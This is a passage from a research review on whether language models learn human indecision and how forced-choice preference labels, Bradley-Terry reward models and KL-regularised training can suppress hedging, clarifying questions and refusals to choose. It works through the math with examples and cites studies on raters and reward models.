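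Too little variation in simulated answers could make a divided population look undecided. Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. If a simulation had the right mean but only 24% of that standard deviation, or about 1.1, most simulated people would answer near the middle. A researcher might read this as neutrality or ambivalence, even though every real respondent held an extreme view. The simulated answers could also cluster at one end, which would make the population appear to agree.

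Comparing models' and people's "don't know" answers would be a more direct test. If a model had learned human indecision, its simulated respondents should give this answer about as often as people do, and on the same questions. There seems to be no published comparison for base models or assistants, although it would need only surveys that already offer the option. Even a close match would not show whether the answers come from an inability to compare the options, because people also say "don't know" when they lack information.

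### Hedging in human, base-model and assistant text

Comparisons of writing style do include base models. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compares human writing with text from six models. The researchers gave each model roughly the first 500 words of thousands of texts, including news, fiction, blogs, academic articles and podcast transcripts, and compared the next 500 words or so that it wrote with the human author's own continuation. Two of the models were base versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were versions of the same models that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, were available only as assistants.

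The researchers measured 66 features of grammar and style. The base models used the most distinctive of these at close to human rates, while the assistants' rates differed much more. For example, the assistants used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people. A simple statistical classifier distinguished base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for most of the assistants. A more flexible classifier did much better on the base models, so their style was still not fully human.

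Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar method and accounted for how human writing also varies between passages. According to the summary of their results in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), base models generally came closer to human style than instruction-tuned ones, and models did better in English than in Czech.

This supports the claim that base models absorb how people write, but it is weak evidence about indecision. Hedging is only one of the 66 features, so a model can be close to human style overall without matching people on hedging. All four Llama 3 models, including the base versions, used words like "barely" and "nearly" less often than people did. The hedging feature itself counts phrases that soften a description, such as "something like" and "almost", so it does not count a sentence like "I can't choose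 between these two jobs". Reinhart and colleagues also removed every text that any model refused to continue or answered with an unusably short response, so their comparison leaves out the clearest refusals.

Ulmer and colleagues compared expressions of uncertainty more directly, though in assistants rather than base models. They gave six commercial assistants exam questions from many subjects, ranked the expressions by how often the assistants used them, and compared these rankings with rankings from human text. The rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.53, where 1 would mean identical orders, so assistants tend to favour the expressions that people favour. The researchers could not confirm that the assistants had been trained on the human texts used in the comparison.

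In another experiment, they asked the same models 250 trivia questions while varying the social situation in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, most of the models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers or not at all, but rarely in both ways. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen answering a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change. It looks more like the human habit of hedging when speaking to superiors, although the prompts may also have led the models to exaggerate it.

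Zhou and colleagues, as cited by Ulmer and colleagues, found that language models rarely express uncertainty and tend to sound confident when they comment on their certainty. This tendency was weaker in models without alignment training, which suggests that this training, including reward for helpfulness, accounts for part of it. But Zhou and colleagues studied confidence in answers, not whether a model can rank options.

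A count of hedges would also combine performed hesitancy with genuine uncertainty. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) observes that computational research on hedging does not separate the two. Answering this question requires measuring how often people and base models write that they can't choose when given the same dilemma. No one seems to have measured this for base models.

An instruction-tuned model may also be as good a record of human populations as its base model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models know about real-world distributions, comparing six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model did at least as well overall, though tuning occasionally worsened results on a particular task. An instruction-tuned model may be better at answering questions about a population even if its base model writes more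 like that population.

### Clarifying questions

Clarifying questions are harder to study in base models, because a question in the output may not be a request for information. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes how base models often respond to a query by repeating it or adding more questions. Given "Should I become a lawyer or a musician?", a base model might continue with "Is 30 too old to change careers?", because web pages often list questions one after another. To measure clarifying questions fairly, a researcher would have to set up the text as a dialogue and have the model write the reply.

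Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used this approach with assistants. They took 100 human conversations each from emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave the model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to label the human and model messages.

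They counted a question as a clarification only if it was about something the other person had already said, such as "Do you mean an orchestra job?" They labelled requests for further information, such as "How would you feel about earning less?", as follow-ups. Both kinds are clarifying questions in the broader sense defined earlier, and the follow-up would probably help more in choosing a career.

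| Share of messages | Human clarifications | GPT-3.5 clarifications | Human follow-ups | GPT-3.5 follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% | 27.87% | 10.78% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% | 12.04% | 11.56% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% | 8.18% | 1.66% |

The models are old, so their figures are weak evidence of what current assistants do, but the human figures are still a useful baseline. People clarified in fewer than 4% of messages, even in conversations where understanding each other mattered, so a model that imitated them perfectly would also rarely clarify. A low rate in a base model would not by itself show that it had failed to learn the behaviour.

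A model also has to ask questions at the right moments, not just often enough. Shaikh and colleagues measured whether the model asked at the same points as the human, using a score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For clarifications, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.23 across the three settings. In a separate comparison on the emotional support conversations, two humans scored about 48.

They did not test a base model, and it is unclear whether anyone else has measured clarifying questions in one. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 failed to learn the behaviour from text or learned it and lost it in later training.

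### Simulated users with no preference

A prompt can also state that a person has no preference, which tests whether a model can play someone without one. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) does this with simulated users. In one task, the user chooses between two phone cases that differ only in colour, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The prompt describes the user as liking or disliking risk, and may add that "The user has no consistent leaning in color saturation".

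Ren and colleagues required a model's choice of colour to stay about the same when the user's attitude to risk changed. A model failed if its probability of choosing a given colour moved by more than 15 percentage points. For example, a model that chose tangerine 70% of the time for a risk-lover and 40% for a risk-avoider would fail. They did not require a 50/50 split, because someone without a preference might usually take the first case they see.

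Across 477 test cases and five models, the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt instead gave the user a definite colour preference, it shifted in at most 3.6%. The models could follow a stated preference but were much worse at acting as if there were none.

In 515 of 800 comparisons on a separate set of questions, a model reported the user's lack of preference with at least 90% accuracy and still shifted its choices with the user's attitude to risk, so the models had not simply overlooked the sentence about colour. Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the point where the model compares the options. When they stopped the model from using the description of risk at that point, the shift fell by 72% to 88%, and the model still reported neutrality accurately. The intervention also weakened choices that were supposed to depend on risk.

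The effect can distort results unrelated to colour. In a simulated investment task, the prompt said that the brochure colours were random and that the user had no colour preference. Changing the user from risk-avoiding to risk-loving raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid label, but by 69.5 points when the labels were swapped.

All five main models had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment does not directly measure what models learn from prediction training. However, Ren and colleagues report that when the prompt left colour preference unstated, the shifts tracked those in the corresponding base models. This suggests that the association between risk and vivid colours was present before assistant training, as we would expect if the models had learned it from text. They caution that the comparison does not establish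 the effects of later training, and it does not show how base models respond to an explicit statement of neutrality.

The prompts also did not say whether the user was indifferent or had a preferential gap, and the task did not require the model to distinguish the two. The researchers did not compare the models with people, either. A person who loves risk and claims no preference between colours might also choose the tangerine case more often than a cautious person would. If so, some of what Ren and colleagues count as failure could be an accurate imitation of how people behave.

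## How forced-choice labels remove incomparability from training data

Raters who compare responses for helpfulness training usually have to pick one of two, even when they can't rank them. The dataset records such a pick in the same way as a clear preference.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Response A recommends law and response B recommends music. Raters compare the responses, not the careers, and they find both well argued but can't say which is better. If they have to pick one anyway, the label doesn't record that they couldn't rank the two. A chatbot could still learn to write "it depends" if raters preferred a third response that did so, although raters may also dislike hedged responses, whether or not they are forced to choose.

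### Why no set of scores fits a preferential gap

Developers usually convert the picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response *x* a score *r*(*x*) and predicts that a rater will prefer *x* to *y* with probability

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, and the predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model is logistic regression on these differences. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' picks as closely as possible.

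This formula can represent indifference. If A and B have the same score, it predicts a 50/50 split between them, and it predicts that an improved version of A will beat B as often as it beats A. A preferential gap violates the second prediction. For example, suppose A+ is response A with one confusing sentence rewritten. Raters might choose A+ over A 95% of the time but split 50/50 between A and B, and between A+ and B.

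No scores fit all three results. The even split between A and B requires *r*(A) = *r*(B), and the even split between A+ and B requires *r*(A+) = *r*(B). Then A+ and A must have the same score, so the model predicts that A+ beats A only 50% of the time.

Fitting the model produces a compromise. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit places B midway between the other two. Setting B's score to 0, A+ gets *d* and A gets −*d*, where

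σ(2*d*) + σ(*d*) = 0.95 + 0.5

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.66, which gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fit gets each response's total number of wins right. With 100 comparisons per pair, A+ wins 145 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 100 and A wins 55, in both the data and the predictions. But the fit understates the one real preference and predicts two that are not in the data. More data in the same proportions would not help. If raters compared A+ with A far more often than the other pairs, the prediction for that pair would approach 95%, but the two false preferences would grow to about 81%.

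Training the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses then favours A+ over B and B over A. One rewritten sentence would determine whether the chatbot leans towards law or music, even though the rewrite didn't help the raters choose between them. A larger reward model would have the same problem if it still gave each response a single number.

The raters' choices in the table could also come from raters who each have a firm preference but disagree with one another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists such disagreement as one way that real data violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. It also cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences among raters who differ requires rankings of at least three responses, because pairwise choices alone cannot reveal it. Forced picks therefore hide both whether raters are torn and whether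 they disagree.

### A rational rater who looks error-prone

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who is forced to choose between incomparable options can make inconsistent picks. Developers often treat such inconsistency as a mistake.

In their model, the person judges options on two criteria and has no fixed way to trade one off against the other. When forced to choose, they put some weight *w* on the first criterion and 1 − *w* on the second, and pick the option with the higher total. The weight varies randomly from one choice to the next around an average *t*. If it varies only a little, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is approximately

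Φ( (*t* *d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂) / (τ |*d*₁ − *d*₂|) )

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are *x*'s leads over *y* on the two criteria, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula has the same form as a standard model of someone who has a single ranking and makes random errors, except that the apparent errors grow when the criteria conflict.

Suppose response A scores 8 for financial realism and 4 for attention to what the user enjoys, while B scores 4 and 8. The rater weights the two criteria equally on average, but the weight varies between judgments with a standard deviation of 0.1, so they choose A over B half the time. If a revision raises A's realism score to 8.2, the rater chooses the revision over the original every time, but over B only about 55% of the time. The revision leads by 0.1 on average in both comparisons, so a model with a constant error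 rate would predict the same percentage for both. This is nearly the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model could not fit.

The misreading affects whether a machine defers. In the robot game described earlier, a robot that is certain what the human wants will act without deferring if the human's forced choices look error-prone, even if the human is rational. Benavoli and colleagues show that letting the human report incomparability solves this problem, because deferring to a rational human is then never worse for the robot than acting alone.

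Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures, which generally force a preference, are "flawed from the start". That goes further than the theorem, which depends on how people choose between options they can't compare. If a rater always applied the same weights, their choices would be perfectly consistent and the labels would show no sign of incomparability. The researchers do note that other ways of choosing can produce the same apparent errors, such as ruling out the clearly worse options and then choosing among the rest partly at random.

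### Inconsistency in real feedback

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistent raters are in two datasets of human feedback. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Both used scales up to 100, so nobody had to pick between two responses. But a rating scale also imposes a complete ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

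A pair of ratings counted as inconsistent if the same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs count as similar, since the paper's appendix gives about 55% for a much larger set of pairs.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters who had no real opinion, and 14 to raters who formed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. In one of the 14, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

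A rater whose weights vary, as in Benavoli and colleagues' model, could change their rating in this way. The greeting is harder to explain through conflict because a rater has so little to weigh. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and PRISM doesn't record what the raters were thinking.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether raters' inconsistency affects the overall harm verdict. They measured how much each person's PluriHarms ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and compared this with the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

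The appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Each panel classified a prompt as harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 points as the dividing line. Panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The flips show that the verdict depends on whose ratings are included, but they don't show that the removed ratings were noise. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild privacy intrusions from serious ones will give more varied ratings within that theme, and so get a higher inconsistency score. Filtering could also remove the people who feel most torn. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve reward models.

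Showing raters some items twice would be more informative, because it helps distinguish raters who are torn from raters who disagree with each other. The researchers suggest that 5% to 8% of each rater's items should be repeats, and estimate that a 5% rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Keeping the reasons on each side

Even consistent labels would lose information, because a single score keeps only the difference in strength between the reasons for each option. Flanigan and Si model the reasons for each option separately. In their model, each of a person's priorities can provide evidence for either option. The total evidence is *s*⁺ for the first option and *s*⁻ for the second.

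- **Indifference.** The sum *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is below a threshold, so there is little reason to choose either option.
- **Conflict.** The sum is above the threshold, but the difference between *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ is small compared with the sum.
- **Preference.** The sum is above the threshold and one side clearly outweighs the other.

Suppose a rater is indifferent when the evidence for the two responses sums to less than 0.25, and otherwise has a clear preference only if the difference is at least a quarter of the sum. A rater with 0.45 in favour of the law response and 0.40 in favour of the music response is in conflict, because the sum is 0.85 and the difference is only 0.05. If two responses differ by one comma, the evidence might be 0.05 for one and 0 for the other. The difference is again 0.05, but the rater is indifferent because the sum is also only 0.05. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference,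 so it treats the two cases identically.

This indifference is looser than the textbook kind, because a small enough improvement may leave the sum below the threshold and the choice unsettled. A researcher using the small-improvement test could then mistake it for incomparability. To tell the two apart, the researcher would also need to know whether the rater had strong reasons on both sides.

Flanigan and Si show that their model reduces to Bradley-Terry when both thresholds are zero and each decision can be judged separately from the rest. The second condition can also fail, for example when someone wants a chatbot to recommend law and music equally often overall. That person has no reason to favour either response in a single comparison, so they might pick at random, and pairwise labels would not show their firm preference about the overall balance.

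Flanigan and Si measured the harm from forced choices by simulating people who chose which of five candidates, each described by five features, should receive something. The learning algorithm estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, assuming that the person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. When the simulated people could not decide, they tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or chose the candidate most similar to themselves.

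The error in the inferred weights reached 14% to 24% of its maximum, depending on how people resolved their indecision. Decisions based on these weights were usually still good, losing only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average. In the worst case, they lost 17% when people used the priority rule, 21% when they tossed coins and 39% when they favoured candidates like themselves. Forced labels can therefore give adequate results in typical cases but misrepresent what people care about and occasionally lead to large mistakes.

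In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. At a moderate level of indecision, the algorithm needed about 25 queries to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 queries, even though these simulated people followed Bradley-Terry exactly. When the algorithm discarded the undecided answers, the error after 100 queries was 0.34, compared with 0.014 when it used them.

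An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice, which shows which side has more support. When the two sides conflict, an undecided answer shows that they are nearly balanced, which narrows the possible weights from both directions. But at the most extreme level of indecision, the idealised forced choices worked better.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the simulations favour undecided answers in two ways. The simulations assume that people report their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but real raters might use the undecided option to avoid effort. The algorithm also selected the most informative queries, and undecided answers might help less if the queries were random. Even so, 18 of 20 participants in interviews about kidney allocation showed indecision when they explained their comparisons aloud.

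### What a tie label repairs

Some rating systems let people call a comparison a tie. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models. For pairs with the smallest margins between the models, the median is 21.1%. People may report ties because the answers are about equally good or because they are torn between them. Either would produce small margins and many ties, so the figures don't show why people chose a tie.

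Offering a tie option also has little effect if developers discard the ties before training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset in which a fixed rule, not human raters, made 3,600 comparisons, of which the developers kept 1,220 after discarding ties. The rule also prevents conflict between criteria, because it checks them in order and stops at the first difference. When a source text contains the answer, the rule ranks a response that stays closer to the text above a more complete one, however much the first leaves out.

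Developers can instead count a tie as half a vote for each side. But if every rater calls A and B a tie, the result is the same 50/50 split as with forced choices, and the Bradley-Terry model produces the same false preferences as before.

Two older statistical models treat ties as a separate outcome. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, requires a response to win by a margin α:

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) − α)

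The probability of a tie is 1 minus the two win probabilities. If α is 1.1 and the scores are equal, each response wins 25% of the time and they tie 50% of the time. If *x* scores 2.2 higher, it wins 75% of the time, loses 4% and ties 21%. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the Davidson model of 1970, in which the tie probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are equal.

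With these models, raters don't have to pick a winner when they see none, and a tie counts as evidence that the scores are close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from training reward models with a tie model, but acknowledges that it lacked a real dataset of human comparisons with ties.

A tie label still doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that ties may occur when the items don't differ in quality or the judge can't detect the difference. Neither explanation covers a rater who clearly sees that one response is better on money and the other on enjoyment.

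Suppose raters report a tie whenever two scores are within 1 point. If A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and A+, an improved version of A, scores 1.2, raters tie A with B and B with A+ but prefer A+ to A. A model with this threshold fits the pattern that Bradley-Terry could not. But a second improvement of the same size would raise A's score to 2.4 and make it beat B. In general, if A and B tie, improving A by more than twice the threshold makes it beat B, so the model can't represent options that remain incomparable after such an improvement.

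Raters who can't trade money off against enjoyment might stay undecided even after an improvement much larger than the smallest one they notice. Benavoli and colleagues also distinguish people who can't detect a small difference from people whose criteria conflict. A researcher could test for such a conflict by making improvements several times larger than the smallest noticeable one.

In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the algorithm learned at almost the same speed whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or just reported being undecided. It was given the relevant features in advance and kept the evidence on each side separate, so it could infer which kind of indecision was more likely. A reward model with a single score has no separate record of the evidence on each side from which to infer this.

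### Labels and scores that allow incomparability

Giving each response two scores solves the original problem. If A scores 8 and 4, A+ scores 8.2 and 4, and B scores 4 and 8, A+ is better than A on one criterion and equal on the other, but neither A nor A+ is better than B on both. Benavoli and colleagues show that an algorithm can infer both scores from choices alone, if people can keep both options when neither is better on every criterion. In their example, the algorithm used 100 simulated choices among 60 options.

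*DPO Unchained* (2025) argues that raters may find some pairs of responses incomparable, and develops a theory of choice in which people can abstain. Abstaining avoids recording a preference the rater doesn't have, but unless the rater gives a reason, it could mean that they couldn't compare the responses, were indifferent between them, or weren't interested.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lets a person answer that two options are incomparable when none of the other answers applies. It assumes that the person values each option on several objectives, and trains a model to predict their answer from the differences between the options on each objective. The extra detail makes computation harder. The paper cites a result that finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of incomplete preferences is NP-hard, meaning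 that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

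## Whether helpfulness training suppresses hedging, questions and refusals to choose

When someone asks a chatbot to choose between law and music, it can recommend one career, say that it depends, or ask what the person wants from a job. If the last two answers score lower than a recommendation, helpfulness training should make them rarer. Researchers have looked for this penalty in raters' choices, in reward models and in finished assistants, but they have mostly used factual questions.

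Evidence about factual hedges is only indirect evidence about incomparable options, because a rater could reasonably dislike a factual hedge and like a hedge about which option to choose. "I think the capital is Nouakchott, but I'm not sure" is a hedge about something the user could look up. But when a user is choosing between two jobs, "It depends on what you want from a career" may be the most accurate answer available, even from someone who knows everything about both.

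### How a small penalty can remove a behaviour

Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring responses but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, so training that maximises its scores without restraint tends to over-optimise for them.

Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of giving response *y* to some prompt, and π(*y*) the new model's probability. Training tries to maximise the average, over the responses the new model writes, of

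*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

The number β sets the price of drifting. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The best possible result is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*, and put this in place of *r*(*y*) in the objective. What remains is β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Training can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when π equals π\*.

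The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β). Suppose a model defers on 20% of its attempts at the career question and makes a recommendation on the rest. The reward model scores deferring 1 point lower than recommending, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of deferring by exp(−1/0.5), or about 0.135. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.034, a probability of about 3%.

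| β | Deferral scored 1 point lower | Deferral scored 0.2 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 18% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 3% |

The effect depends only on the ratio of the penalty to β, so a small penalty has the same effect as a large one if β is proportionally smaller. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.2 points means raters choose the recommendation over the deferral 55% of the time. Raters who are nearly evenly split could therefore produce an assistant that hardly ever defers.

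The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training doesn't reach. The formula also takes the scores for each prompt as given. A reward model whose training examples of hedging were mostly about facts may penalize hedges about careers in the same way, or it may have learned to treat the two differently. How far the evidence on factual hedging applies to hedging about careers depends largely on which of these is true.

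### What raters penalise

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four sets of comparisons, one of them synthetic, that developers had used to train an open reward model. They counted expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" and "maybe", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred the uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those that expressed certainty.

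Raters preferred plain statements to expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The bias against hedging is small, but as the table above shows, a small bias can have a large effect on the trained model.

Another of the group's experiments suggests that raters might dislike hedges because they give the user more work. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities and the opening words of a computer agent's reply, such as "I think it's". People could rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

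Hedges were still useful to people who could learn what they meant. In a version with 50 rounds of feedback, the agent hedged when it was wrong and sounded confident when it was right, and people made the correct decision 97% of the time. A rater who compares two isolated responses gets no such feedback and may see a hedge only as an inconvenience.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on incomparable options because its datasets exclude questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recognisable features, so they did not have to decide in advance which features to look for. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each one changed a response's chance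 of being preferred, controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
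| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, and they fit the idea that raters discourage indecision. The last row is the closest to incomparability, and it shows almost no effect. Raters in PRISM, who often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, disliked both firm opinions and refusals to take any stance, and preferred responses that set out several viewpoints.

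These results suggest that raters object more to a response with no useful information than to one that doesn't recommend an option. "I can't say which career is better" would then be rated poorly, while "law is safer financially, but you might miss playing every day" could be rated well without recommending either.

Movva and colleagues caution that their estimates are correlations, so a feature may predict a rater's choice without causing it. A model can still learn the correlation. In their example, HH-RLHF raters may simply want a helpful answer where one is possible, but a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether. They also find that many preferences vary or even reverse between datasets. Developers often mix datasets, so the penalty on an undecided answer could depend on the mixture.

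Refusing a toxic request and declining to choose between options are different behaviours and need separate treatment. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there. But Movva and colleagues checked the strongest examples and found that the models were mostly declining toxic requests while their rivals complied. These votes therefore don't show that users dislike a model declining to choose their career. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found more generally that people dislike responses in which a model admits its limits.

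Some comparisons can't show whether raters prefer hedging. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other took 53 words to say that it depends on the person's taste. Raters disagreed about which was better, and the researchers attributed this to length. When both responses leave the choice open, a label can only show which kind of open answer the rater preferred. Raters can teach a model to stop hedging only if some pairs contain one response that hedges and one that doesn't.

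### How reward models and model judges score indecision

Zhou and colleagues also tested the open reward model directly. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with openings like those in the trivia game. The model scored plain openings 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

If we read the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings as a Bradley-Terry difference, the plain one should win 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters showed. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the raters compared complete texts that differed in many ways, while the reward model scored fragments that contained no answer. But a language model in training can vary its wording without changing the rest of a response, so the penalty for wording alone matters.

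Zhang and colleagues studied how reward models handle pairs of responses that people find hard to rank, using two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, the share was 24%.

A reward model should give nearly equal scores to responses that raters can't choose between. Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest open reward models of the time, gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a winner, and still gave it 76% on pairs that most raters called a tie. The researchers also trained their own reward models, which favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label.

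They then checked whether a small difference in scores could identify the divisive pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reward models that gave each response a single score achieved 0.40 to 0.49. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. A wide range doesn't show whether individual raters are torn or raters disagree with each other.

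Developers also use language models as judges, in place of human raters or to evaluate finished assistants. Zhang and colleagues had such a judge give responses to ambiguous requests a score out of 10. Responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, while those that answered several possible interpretations averaged 8.48. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Six of these were ambiguous requests to which some model had replied with a clarifying question, and that reply lost in five of the six. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the scores.

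This penalty is for asking, and the higher-scoring response did not commit to a single answer either. On the career question, the judge would presumably score "law if you want security, music if you would regret giving it up" higher than "Which matters more to you, security or music?" In both responses, the choice still depends on the user's preferences. Training on such a judge's scores might therefore replace questions with conditional answers without making the model more likely to choose. A researcher who counted only questions would see indecision disappear, even though there might be no change if conditional answers were counted too.

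The way a model declines also affects its score. Among refusals of potentially harmful requests on which raters disagreed, the judge favoured refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help in 77% of comparisons, but those that flatly stated an inability to comply in only 22%. If the pattern extends to personal dilemmas, training would preserve replies like "a careers adviser could help you think this through" better than "I can't make this choice for you", although both are deferrals.

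More recent model judges may penalise uncertainty more than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human preferences with those of three model judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All three favoured responses that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over responses that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. This contrast combines several qualities, so the judges may have been responding to concreteness alone. But if they do penalise uncertainty, replacing human raters with models would strengthen the pressure against undecided answers, even where human raters would have accepted them.

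### Models before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models at successive stages of training. Zhou and colleagues asked three related OpenAI models multiple-choice exam questions and prompted them to state how certain they were. The first was a base model, the second had learned from examples of good answers, and the third had also been trained on human feedback. The researchers compared base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 in the same way. Models without human-feedback training used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while models with it used more expressions of certainty.

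The formula predicts this if the reward model penalises hedges. However, OpenAI's models may have differed in other ways, and all the questions had correct answers.

Across nine assistants, only about 5% of answers to plain exam questions expressed any certainty or uncertainty, but 65% did when the prompt asked for it. Training had made hedging rare by default without removing the ability, as we would expect if training lowers the probability of hedging and a prompt can raise it again. The hedges also carried some information, since 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of confident ones.

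Shaikh and colleagues studied questions instead of hedges, and ran the training themselves, so they knew what had changed between versions. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of assistant conversations. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), using comparisons from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. DPO adjusts the language model from comparisons without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same optimum as the formula above. At ten points in each stage, the researchers had the model write a supporter's messages in the emotional support conversations described earlier.

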